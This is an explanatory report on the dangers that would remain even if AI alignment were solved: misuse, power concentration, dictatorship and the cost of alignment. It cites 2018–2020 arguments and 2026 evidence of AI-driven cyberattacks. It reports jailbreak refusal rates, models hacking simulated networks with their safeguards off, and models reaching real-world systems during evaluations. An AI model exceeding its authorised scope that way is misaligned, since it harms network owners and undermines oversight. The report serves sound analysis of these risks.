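# Problems that remain if AI alignment is solved: the arguments of 2018–2020

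## What did "solving alignment" mean, and what did it leave out?

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Developers usually train a system to score well on some measure, but a system can score well without doing what they intended. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives the example of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that got a high score by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. A far more capable system with the same kind of fault might do irreversible harm. The extreme case is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

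Between 2018 and 2020, several researchers asked how the arrival of advanced AI could still go badly even if researchers solved technical alignment. This report calls the dangers that would remain "leftover problems". An obedient system carries out bad orders as reliably as good ones. Its owner may use it to take power, and many such systems, each serving a different owner, may together produce a result that none of the owners wanted.

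Alignment as a whole is still unsolved, but *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, describes most current large language models as "pretty well aligned." Systems that mostly obey therefore already exist, so some of the problems that would remain after alignment is solved can arise before then.

The people who made these arguments formed a small circle. Allan Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and wrote the field's research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018). Paul Christiano worked on the safety team at OpenAI and was also a research associate at the same Oxford institute (Bergal 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*). Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter,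 which summarised new work for the rest. Others posted on two internet forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They read one another's drafts; Dafoe's acknowledgements list several dozen people from this community. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Dafoe also warned that his agenda dealt with extreme risks because its audience cared about extreme stakes, and that this did not necessarily mean such outcomes were likely.

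### Intent alignment

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) proposed a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This is now usually called intent alignment. The operator, or "controller", can be a person, a firm or a state.

Alignment, in Christiano's sense, describes what a system is trying to do and leaves aside its knowledge and ability. He compared an aligned system to a human assistant who works as hard as possible to do what an employer wants, but who can still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. In his example, A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. A's behaviour still counts as aligned because A was trying to do what H wants. A more serious mistake on Christiano's list is that an aligned AI might build an unaligned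 AI while trying to build an aligned one.

The definition also leaves out the question of which goals are right. Christiano kept it narrow because a broader definition would include many subproblems that he thought were much less urgent and likely to need entirely different techniques. He was dividing up the work, which doesn't imply that the excluded problems will be solved without further effort.

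He conceded that the definition was "extremely imprecise". It is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to a machine-learning system, and one cannot simply infer the system's motive from its training objective. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to maximise it. He considered "what H wants" even harder to define.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", and required them to achieve those intentions robustly. A well-meaning but incompetent system fails this test, though it passes Christiano's. Neither test depends on whether the user's intentions are good, so a competent system that helps its user defraud a pensioner passes both.

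### Christiano's map and the alignment tax

In August 2019 Christiano gave a talk in San Francisco, published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), that treated intent alignment as one part of a larger goal. According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Christiano divided "making AI go well" into three tasks: making AI competent, making it aligned, and coping with its impacts. Competence includes much that other people classify as safety, including most work on reliability and the ability to understand humans well. Coping with impacts covers what happens to the world once capable systems exist, whoever they serve, and includes most of the problems that would remain after alignment is solved.

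Racing between developers is harder to place, because Christiano's alignment branch covers the alignment tax as well as alignment techniques, and so includes some of the politics of AI. The alignment tax is the extra money, time or performance that a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the first recorded use to this talk, in which Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". One way to deal with the tax is to get developers to accept it, by persuading important ones to care or by drawing up agreements that make it easier for them to accept it together. The other is to reduce it through technical research, by improving the kinds of algorithm that people already know how to align or by finding ways to align the kinds that already perform best.

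Nobody knew in 2018 how large the tax would be, and Dafoe laid out the range of opinion. On the easy view, preventing catastrophe costs perhaps 1 to 10 percent as much as developing the system. On the middle view, it costs 10 to 100 percent as much. On the hard view, it costs more than 100 percent as much, and building a safe superintelligence is like landing on the moon without any test launches beforehand.

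People disagree most about what would happen in the middle band. Some expect ordinary commercial incentives to be enough, since companies do not want their products to fail. Others expect incentives to improve after a few accidents bring lawsuits and regulation. Dafoe points out in a footnote that this assumes recoverable accidents will come before an unrecoverable one. Others expect humanity to muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. Pessimists think overconfidence and the pursuit of profit and power will make developers too impatient to do the necessary safety work, particularly if it takes two years and cannot begin until the system exists.

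Whether developers accept the tax depends on both its size and the value of a performance advantage. They can accept a moderate tax if slightly better performance earns a slightly better return, but even a small tax may tempt them to skip alignment if a slight edge wins a whole market or a war.

Later researchers measured something they also called an "alignment tax". Wiktionary quotes a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, which found that larger language models "do not incur significant alignment taxes", and a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, which called a tax undesirable because it encourages people to use models that are more capable but unaligned. The 2021 finding gives the easy view some support, but it concerns language models of that period, and the tax may be quite different for a system whose work humans cannot check.

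Christiano thought that the failure to align AI accounts for a minority of how far humanity is likely to fall short of its potential. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of an AI safety podcast, he guessed that this failure makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. That figure allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. He put the loss close to 100 percent if alignment definitely failed as badly as possible.

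In the same interview he named other dangers. AI will speed up events in general, so the next great war may come sooner. Whether to call that an AI risk seemed to him a question of classification, like whether to call nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution. He also thought that a later civilisation, run largely by AI systems, would face many such dangers, so they were in some sense not for people today to deal with. The exceptions were problems of the early transition, before AI systems are competent enough to help. Of these, he was most scared of damage to the process by which people work out what they want.

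### Whose values?

Gabriel, of the AI company DeepMind, instead divided alignment into two parts. The technical part is how to get values or principles into a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative part is which values to put there and who may choose them. He also distinguished a minimalist aim, which is to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist aim, which is to align AI with the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the whole world. He observed that systems could meet the minimalist standard and still be a long way from what is best.

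Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first build a system able to take any values and everyone else can argue about the values later. His argument starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Such an agent fits most naturally with moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total happiness. It fits less well with individual rights, which forbid certain acts whatever the total. The choice of technique may therefore narrow the choice of values before anyone has debated them. Gabriel offers this as a possibility, and it depends on facts about training methods that can change. If it holds, some of the problems that remain after alignment is solved begin during the technical work.

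Engineers also cannot avoid the normative question by having a system learn values from human behaviour. Someone must still decide whose behaviour it learns from, and whether to include fanatics and sociopaths.

Gabriel then goes through six things that an AI could be aligned with, and finds a gap in each. An AI that follows instructions may take them too literally, as in the story of King Midas. Intentions are better, but a person can intend something irrational, misinformed or cruel. The preferences that people reveal by their choices include addictive and malicious ones, and people who have always had little may have learned to want little. Correcting those preferences for ignorance and bad reasoning is not enough, because a well-informed, clear-thinking person can still want to hurt someone. A person's objective interests are a safer guide, but stealing may be in someone's interest even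 though they have no right to steal. The last option is values, meaning what an individual or a society believes the AI morally ought to do, but this leaves open whose values to use. Gabriel argues that the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles among people who reasonably disagree, and that finding the true moral theory and installing it in an AI would not accomplish this.

The two definitions therefore give opposite results in some cases. Suppose a man asks an AI system to help him poison a business rival, and it does. The system is aligned with him by Christiano's definition, but it fails the standard that Gabriel ends with.

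Most research has stayed on Christiano's side of this distinction. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, note that most technical discussion assumes one person and one agent, and call for serious thought about alignment with society as well. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature survey, still found that there was less work on the normative part than on the technical part, and that most of the normative work was conceptual.

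### Four meanings of "solved"

Which problems remain depends on what "solved" means, and the word has at least four meanings in this debate. Suppose a laboratory discovers a training method that reliably produces intent-aligned systems but raises their development cost by 50 percent.

In the weakest sense, alignment is now solved because a method exists. Anyone who wants an aligned system and can afford the extra 50% cost can have one, but developers may not use the method. A company a few months behind its rival may skip it and hope for the best. Race dynamics, in which developers give up safety or other values to be first, therefore matter most under this meaning of "solved". Misalignment also remains a problem, since the world may know how to prevent it and fail to do so.

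Suppose next that further research improves the method until *it takes almost no extra resources and everyone uses it*. Developers no longer have the main reason to skip it. They may still race, and may still neglect things the method does not provide, such as thorough testing of whether a system is competent at its job. Even with everyone using it, somebody may apply the method badly, or an aligned AI may build an unaligned one by mistake, as in Christiano's case.

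A stronger claim is that *every deployed system serves its controller*. If no AI works against the person, firm or state that runs it, machines taking control from humans is no longer a concern. Misuse and concentration of power remain in full, because a system that obeys a fraudster or a dictator still counts as aligned. Conflict between controllers also remains, since two hostile states with perfectly loyal military AIs may still go to war.

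In the strongest sense, solving alignment means that *every system serves humanity*. Almost no problems would then remain except honest mistakes, because the definition rules out the others. A system that serves humanity as a whole will not help with a coup or hand all the gains to its owner. But to build one, somebody would first have to settle how to weigh the claims of people who disagree, which is Gabriel's normative problem and also much of politics.

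Some disagreements about whether alignment is "enough" come from switching between these meanings. Having a method is obviously not enough, since people can decline to use it. If every system serves humanity, that is enough nearly by definition. The claims worth arguing about concern the two cases in between, where alignment is widely used or works everywhere and each system still serves its own controller.

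### What solving alignment would remove

Dafoe's agenda contains the best-known early list of other dangers. It names four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The first is robust totalitarianism, repressive rule made very hard to overthrow by lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors. The second is war between great powers, possibly nuclear. AI might give an advantage to whoever strikes first, shift the balance of power so fast that a state prefers to fight early, or let a crisis escalate faster than humans can manage. The third is broadly superhuman systems that are not fully aligned with human values, a danger Dafoe thought much greater if laboratories and countries are racing. The fourth is value erosion, the gradual loss of things people care about because competitors who sacrifice them win.

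Solving alignment, in the sense that every system serves its controller, directly removes one of the four items on Dafoe's list. Dafoe attached no probabilities to the items, so someone who thinks misaligned AI is far more likely than the rest could accept the list and still put nearly all their effort into alignment. Solving alignment may also have indirect effects, both good and bad. Trustworthy AI advisers and mediators might help states avoid a war, while dependable autonomous weapons might make starting one more tempting.

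The list is also limited to catastrophes. Elsewhere the agenda covers job losses, inequality and a world market controlled by a few firms. Dafoe wrote that even in a world that avoided all these dangers, people would have to decide what they want and what they ought to want. He expected the right institutions to provide most of the protection against all four risks, a claim that needs separate examination.

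A few months later Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, explained why policymakers tended to overlook much of this. Analysts usually sorted the dangers into two kinds. Accident risk is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse risk is harm from a person who uses a system unethically, for instance to make fake videos for political disruption. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, where an engineer should have been more careful or somebody should have stopped a wrongdoer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which comes from the incentives and the environment that a technology creates. Their example was the railways of 1914. On one prominent account, which historians still dispute, Europe's interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions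 about mobilising their armies, and so helped to cause a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. The trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them. Changing one person's behaviour does little to reduce a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

Intent alignment prevents only those accidents that happen because a system is pursuing the wrong goal. A car that misreads the road fails through incompetence, which is a different branch on Christiano's map. Real accidents often have mixed causes. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched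 the brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project.

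## What harm could people do with an AI that obeys them?

Making an AI system serve its controller does not improve the controller's goals. Many of the limits on criminals, terrorists and repressive governments are practical. They lack skills, so they need helpers, who may botch the job, lose their nerve or go to the police. A capable AI system can supply the skills, and an aligned one will also follow orders, whereas a misaligned one might ignore them or pursue some other goal. The reliability that makes an aligned system more useful for legitimate work, such as accounting, therefore also makes it more useful for fraud.

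This argument doesn't show how much extra harm to expect. Banks, hospitals and police forces would have obedient AI too, and most people do not want to hurt anyone. The amount of harm depends on how much attackers gain compared with defenders, and on how much damage a single successful attack can do.

### Users and controllers

Misuse by an ordinary user and misuse by whoever controls the system need different remedies. A company that runs an AI system on its own computers can train it to refuse some requests, watch for suspicious activity and close users' accounts. If the wrongdoer is the company itself, or a state that owns the system or has taken it over, nobody is in a position to block its orders. At the extreme, such a company or state could use obedient systems to seize power.

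A user can also become a controller by getting a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Some developers publish their weights, and a thief could copy weights that are kept private. Anyone with a copy can run the model and retrain it, and the developer can't stop them by closing their account.

Restricting access to an AI does not restrain whoever controls it, because they already have access. Courts, regulators, rival states, or employees who refuse to cooperate have to restrain them instead.

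### What the 2018 forecasters expected

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues tried to forecast how people would use AI to attack others. The 26 authors included Dafoe and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. They considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They left out harms that arise without malice, such as those from races between developers, though they thought these urgent.

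Brundage and colleagues expected AI to expand existing threats. A trained system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and extra copies can repeat the task many times. Software and research findings also spread quickly. They therefore expected that more people would be able to carry out a given attack, that attacks could happen more often, and that attackers would target victims who had not been worth the effort before.

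The main example is spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker tailors a message to one victim. Tailored messages work better than generic ones but take skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between quality and quantity. Automation weakens that trade-off. It may also make people more willing to attack, because they can stay anonymous and need not face the victim. Brundage and colleagues note that even military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. Full automation would also remove the restraint of having to watch.

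They also expected new threats. AI systems might do things no person can, such as steering every drone in a large swarm, and defenders who adopted AI would be exposed to its weaknesses. Finally, they thought the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

Brundage and colleagues applied these ideas to digital, physical and political security. Digital security concerns attacks on computer systems, and physical security concerns attacks on people and infrastructure, for instance with drones. They expected attackers to gain an advantage in physical security in the near term, because defences need a lot of capital while the means of attack are spreading widely. Political security concerns surveillance, propaganda and faked recordings, which they considered most dangerous in authoritarian states.

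One of their political scenarios follows Avinash, a man who writes angry posts about corruption and buys materials for a protest. A police officer comes to his workplace because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a potential threat. The officer dismisses his objections by citing the system's 99.9 percent accuracy. The system may be working as the state wishes, so limits on what ordinary users can do with AI would not help him.

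The paper made four broad recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
- Researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and warn the relevant people when they foresee a harmful application.
- The field should borrow practices from areas such as computer security, which have longer experience of research that can help or harm.
- More kinds of expert should join the discussion.

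The more specific ideas included assessing the risks of some research before publishing it and licensing access to powerful systems through a central provider. These measures are sensible against criminals, but they do much less against a government that misuses AI, because they rely on governments and developers to act in good faith.

### When one person can do enormous damage

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck.

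Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that people could instead have made a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But he could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government banned physics, clever people would try to guess the reason. Eventually the method would get out, and people would use it to destroy cities.

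Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things almost everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

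Ease of use matters because it increases the number of people able to do harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would commit some terrible act if able to. If a thousand people are able, the chance that at least one does it is about 0.1 percent. If five million are able, the chance is above 99 percent. This assumes that people act independently and that those who are able are no more or less willing than anyone else. The number of successful attacks needed to devastate civilisation depends on the weapon. Bostrom's easy bomb would need hundreds of users, each destroying a city, whereas a single release of a deadly enough biological agent might be enough.

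Bostrom's paper covers technology in general, but its argument applies directly to obedient AI. An AI that gives expert help to anyone who asks increases the number of people able to do great harm, without changing how many want to. It may also remove a safeguard, since someone who wants to do great harm today may have to spend years acquiring the skill, among colleagues who might notice something wrong.

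Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restrict technological development, change the distribution of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He sees limited promise in the first two, and he thinks stopping technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe. That leaves policing and governance. For inventions like the easy bomb, he concludes that the world would need ubiquitous, real-time surveillance, which in some scenarios would have to be running before anyone invents the weapon.

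Those remedies are themselves dangerous. Surveillance that could catch every would-be mass murderer could also catch every dissident, and Dafoe thinks ubiquitous sensors are among the things that could make totalitarian rule robust. If an effective world government turned oppressive, people might have no other state to flee to. Bostrom says his argument by no means settles whether such changes are desirable, but he suggests that even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent occasional region-wide destruction. They might well, but they would have to accept the surveillance before anyone had proven that the technology in question would cause such destruction.

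He also lists narrower protections. Governments could require background checks in some biological laboratories, and a small number of closely monitored firms could make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own machines. Companies that keep an AI model on their own servers and sell access to it do something similar. This reduces misuse by users, but it leaves more power with the few firms in control and so can make misuse by those firms worse.

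### Would an aligned system refuse?

One objection is that a well-designed AI would refuse to help a murderer. Commercial chatbots already refuse many harmful requests, and they can still be aligned in Christiano's sense if the operator whose wishes count is the developer and the developer doesn't want its product used for crime.

This reply holds to some extent for ordinary users. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on "jailbreaks", requests worded to get past a model's restrictions, in this case to get forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

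A refusal rate of 91.5 percent may stop fewer than 91.5 percent of attackers, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59 percent chance that at least one worked. Real attempts are not independent, since some tricks work repeatedly and others never do, and a user who keeps trying may attract attention. Refusing every suspicious request would also block legitimate security work, because a company looking for flaws in its own software asks for much the same help as an attacker looking for flaws in somebody else's.

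An AI that refuses harmful requests because its developer wants it to does not protect people from the developer. It will stop refusing when the developer wants something else.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed something close to an AI aligned with society as a whole. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he calls for machines that are uncertain about human preferences, learn them from people's choices, and take account of many people instead of one. These machines would ask permission and allow people to switch them off. They would have reason to refuse to help a poisoner, since the victim's preferences count too.

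Russell begins his last chapter, "Problem Solved?", by saying that provably beneficial AI would eliminate the risk of losing control over superintelligent machines. He qualifies this in the next paragraph, where he writes that "Bondian villains may circumvent our safeguards" and let loose superintelligences that nobody can control. These villains release a different kind of machine rather than persuade a beneficial one to do evil, so misuse can bring back the misalignment that researchers had learned to prevent.

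Somebody also has to choose to build the beneficial machine, and everyone who could build another kind has to refrain from doing so. A dictator who wants a tool for finding dissidents has no reason to order one that is designed to account for the dissidents' wishes.

### The evidence from 2026

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They cited a survey at Black Hat, a computer-security conference, in which 62 percent of respondents expected such attacks within a year. The evidence on what AI systems can do in this area is now much stronger.

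The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it, but on December 1 the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, without human help.

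*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack a network on its own. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The test had important limits. The institute ran the models without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could get them to do. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing safeguards do, however, make the test more relevant to misuse by whoever controls a model, since they can run it without safeguards too.

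OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and more inclined to respect security boundaries and stay within its authorised scope. Yet with the safeguards off, Astra was far better at breaking into the institute's network. Better alignment may not have caused the improvement, since Astra is also more capable overall, but the better-aligned model was still more dangerous in the hands of a controller who wanted to attack.

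A developer can restrict access to a model it considers dangerous. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to critical industry partners, citing elevated cybersecurity risks. The restriction is not evidence that anyone had misused the model.

One company's caution also has limited effect when another company develops a similarly capable model. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4 percent on the AI Security Institute's expert-level challenges, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations.

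In September 2026, the journalist Alexander Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations. These cases were not criminal attacks, but they suggest that the models' hacking ability extends beyond simulations.

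By November 24, according to the NCSC in Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. One of the tools involved was reportedly used in an incident that compromised the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of such tools, combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Both let attackers avoid the restrictions a developer places on its users, because an open model can run outside the developer's control and a reseller hides the real customer.

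These attacks best fit the first of the 2018 predictions by Brundage and colleagues, that AI would expand existing threats. The NCSC found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise describes AI as unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. This rise, however, came more than three years after the predictions' five-year window had closed.

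The prediction that attacks would become harder to trace has less support so far. The tools make a lot of noise on a network, so defenders can easily detect them. This is weak evidence against the prediction, however, because defenders are more likely to notice and report noisy attacks. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

For now, attackers seem to have the advantage over defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, because autonomous defensive systems are not mature enough to rely on. Alignment could help defenders more than attackers by making AI more trustworthy. An attacker may not mind if an unreliable AI damages the network it has broken into, but a hospital cannot let an AI run its network if it might shut down the wrong machine. In computer security, solving alignment might therefore reduce misuse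 overall, even though each attacker would have a better tool. It would help less with a weapon like Bostrom's easy bomb, against which there may be no defence.

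## Could aligned AI concentrate power in a few hands?

A government that wants to crush its opponents usually has the weapons and skills to do it, but it also needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. AI could let a ruler replace these people with machines. Alignment makes the machines more useful for this purpose, because a dictator can't safely rely on machines that might ignore orders or pursue their own goals.

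Dafoe's 2018 agenda lists six factors that help determine how liberal and democratic a government is. One is how evenly people share control over wealth. The other five are technologies for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. AI could change all six. Surveillance, repression and persuasion mostly help whoever already holds power, and together they make up the danger Dafoe called robust totalitarianism.

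### Ruling without consent

To suppress opposition, a ruler first has to find it. Secret police once needed officers to read letters and informers to report on their neighbours, and some of those people sympathised with the victims. Dafoe thought that ordinary digital life would soon produce enough information to find opponents without officers or informers. Search queries, emails, phone signals and face recognition could together reveal what people do, intend and feel, and who their friends are. A state could then break up an opposition group before it grew large enough to be a threat.

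The same information helps with persuasion, because a message works better when its author knows the reader. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe pointed out that much advertising research already aims to change how particular individuals feel about something.

The greatest change from the past would come from weapons. Dafoe said in the interview that many authoritarian governments fell because the army would not fire on citizens. Autonomous weapons whose chain of command bypasses human soldiers would remove that protection, a danger he called "robotic repression". He thought a state could do all this with the AI of 2018, given more data, sensors and computing power, so this part of the argument does not depend on superintelligence.

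Even partial automation could make an illegal seizure of power much easier. Suppose a leader needs 20 officers, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing and exposing the plot. The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12 percent. If machines replace 17 of them, the chance that the remaining three cooperate is about 73 percent. Real officers do not decide independently, since each watches what the others do, and a careful plotter would recruit friends first. But it is still easier to find enough willing people when a plot needs fewer of them.

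An army of machines would still need people to repair it, supply it and update its software, at least until machines could do that work too. The ruler who commanded it would depend on a small number of technicians, who would have a lot of bargaining power. So the ruler's need for other people's consent would probably shrink for some time before it disappeared, if it ever did.

### What citizens could gain

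Dafoe also described ways AI could strengthen citizens against the state. A personal AI adviser could help people take part in politics with better information and less effort. Software could search social media for support for a neglected position and assemble a new coalition around it. Voters could also make more complicated commitments. For example, an American might promise to vote for a third-party candidate if 40 percent of the electorate agreed to do the same, which would remove the fear of wasting a vote. Automatic translation could help people cooperate across languages, and trusted lie detection could reward politicians for being sincere, although it might also reward those who deceive themselves.

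Surveillance also has good uses. States could use it to check that others were keeping an agreement about AI, or to stop someone from building a weapon that could destroy the world. Cryptography might reduce the loss of privacy. Homomorphic encryption, for instance, lets a computer analyse data without decrypting them, so the police could search for evidence of a crime without reading everybody's messages. Although this limits how much the police learn from each search, it does not by itself limit what they search for, so a government could use the same method to look for signs of dissent.

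Dafoe expected good personal AI advisers to arrive late, because they seemed to need AI close to human level, whereas face recognition did not. Rulers would then have had years to use tools such as face recognition before citizens got advisers. Chatbots can already explain a bill or compare party programmes, so at least modest advisers have arrived sooner. But most people use an adviser that a company controls, and the company could change the advice.

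Tools for collective action are also much less useful to people who are not free to act. In a democracy, software that finds the supporters of a neglected cause can help them meet, but a police state can use it to identify them. The counterweights therefore seem likely to protect a working democracy, but unlikely to free people from a dictatorship that already has the other tools.

### Constitution design

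If a single developer builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that reliably obeys, somebody must decide who may give it orders, which orders it should refuse, and how to remove the people in charge. In 2020 Dafoe asked how the developer should institutionalise control over its superintelligence and share what it produces. He called this the problem of "constitution design" and thought a solution would amount to a constitution over superintelligence.

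National constitutions depend on people being willing to disobey whoever breaks them. If a president ignores a court, officials and soldiers have to choose whom to obey, and the president stays in power only while enough of them side with the president. A superintelligence would make that choice according to its training, so its designers would have to settle in advance some questions that human constitutions leave to people's judgment in a crisis.

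Dafoe's agenda from two years earlier includes some possible parts of such a constitution. AI scientists could have representatives where decisions are made, whistleblowers could have incentives and protection, and the parties could negotiate explicitly over the system's goals. Dafoe also asked whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities. If they could, legislators with no technical training might be able to judge a system's objectives, and inspectors might be able to verify those objectives without learning the secrets of how the system works.

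Much of this relies on the developer's good will, since the developer would write the limits on its own power. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but a company can break such a promise if nobody outside can enforce it.

### Could a bad regime last forever?

Dictatorships have always ended or changed, so the claim that AI would make one permanent needs a separate argument. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Ord (2020) counts a permanent bad regime as an existential catastrophe, like extinction or the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. He calls it an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value."

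Ord sorts such dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system, but everyone is stuck in it, as when each person gains by using up a shared resource and all lose when it runs out. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants the system and imposes it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, most people are content, even though their world lacks most of what could have made it valuable.

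Robust totalitarianism is an enforced dystopia, at least at first. If the rulers were persuasive enough, later generations might come to approve of the regime, making it a desired dystopia that needed little force. A regime doesn't have to be especially cruel to qualify. One that kept everyone fed and safe could still permanently rule out most of the good that humanity might have achieved, though people with different moral views will disagree about which regimes do that.

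History offers little support for the idea that a totalitarian regime could last forever. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years, and the Nazis ruled Germany for twelve. North Korea's Kim dynasty has lasted more than 75 years, which is long for a totalitarian state. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, one of Dafoe's Oxford colleagues, was not confident that much of importance would lock in.

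The usual reply is that past regimes fell for particular reasons, and that AI could remove them. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by an organisation that gives career advice, identifies three such reasons:

- **External competition.** Other states defeated Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in war. A state with far better AI than its rivals might be able to conquer or coerce them.
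- **Internal resistance.** Rival factions and popular movements have undermined many regimes. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could crush a movement while it was still small.
- **Succession.** Regimes often soften or collapse after a leader dies or steps down. An AI system could go on pursuing the leader's goals, with many copies and error-correcting software to keep those goals from changing.

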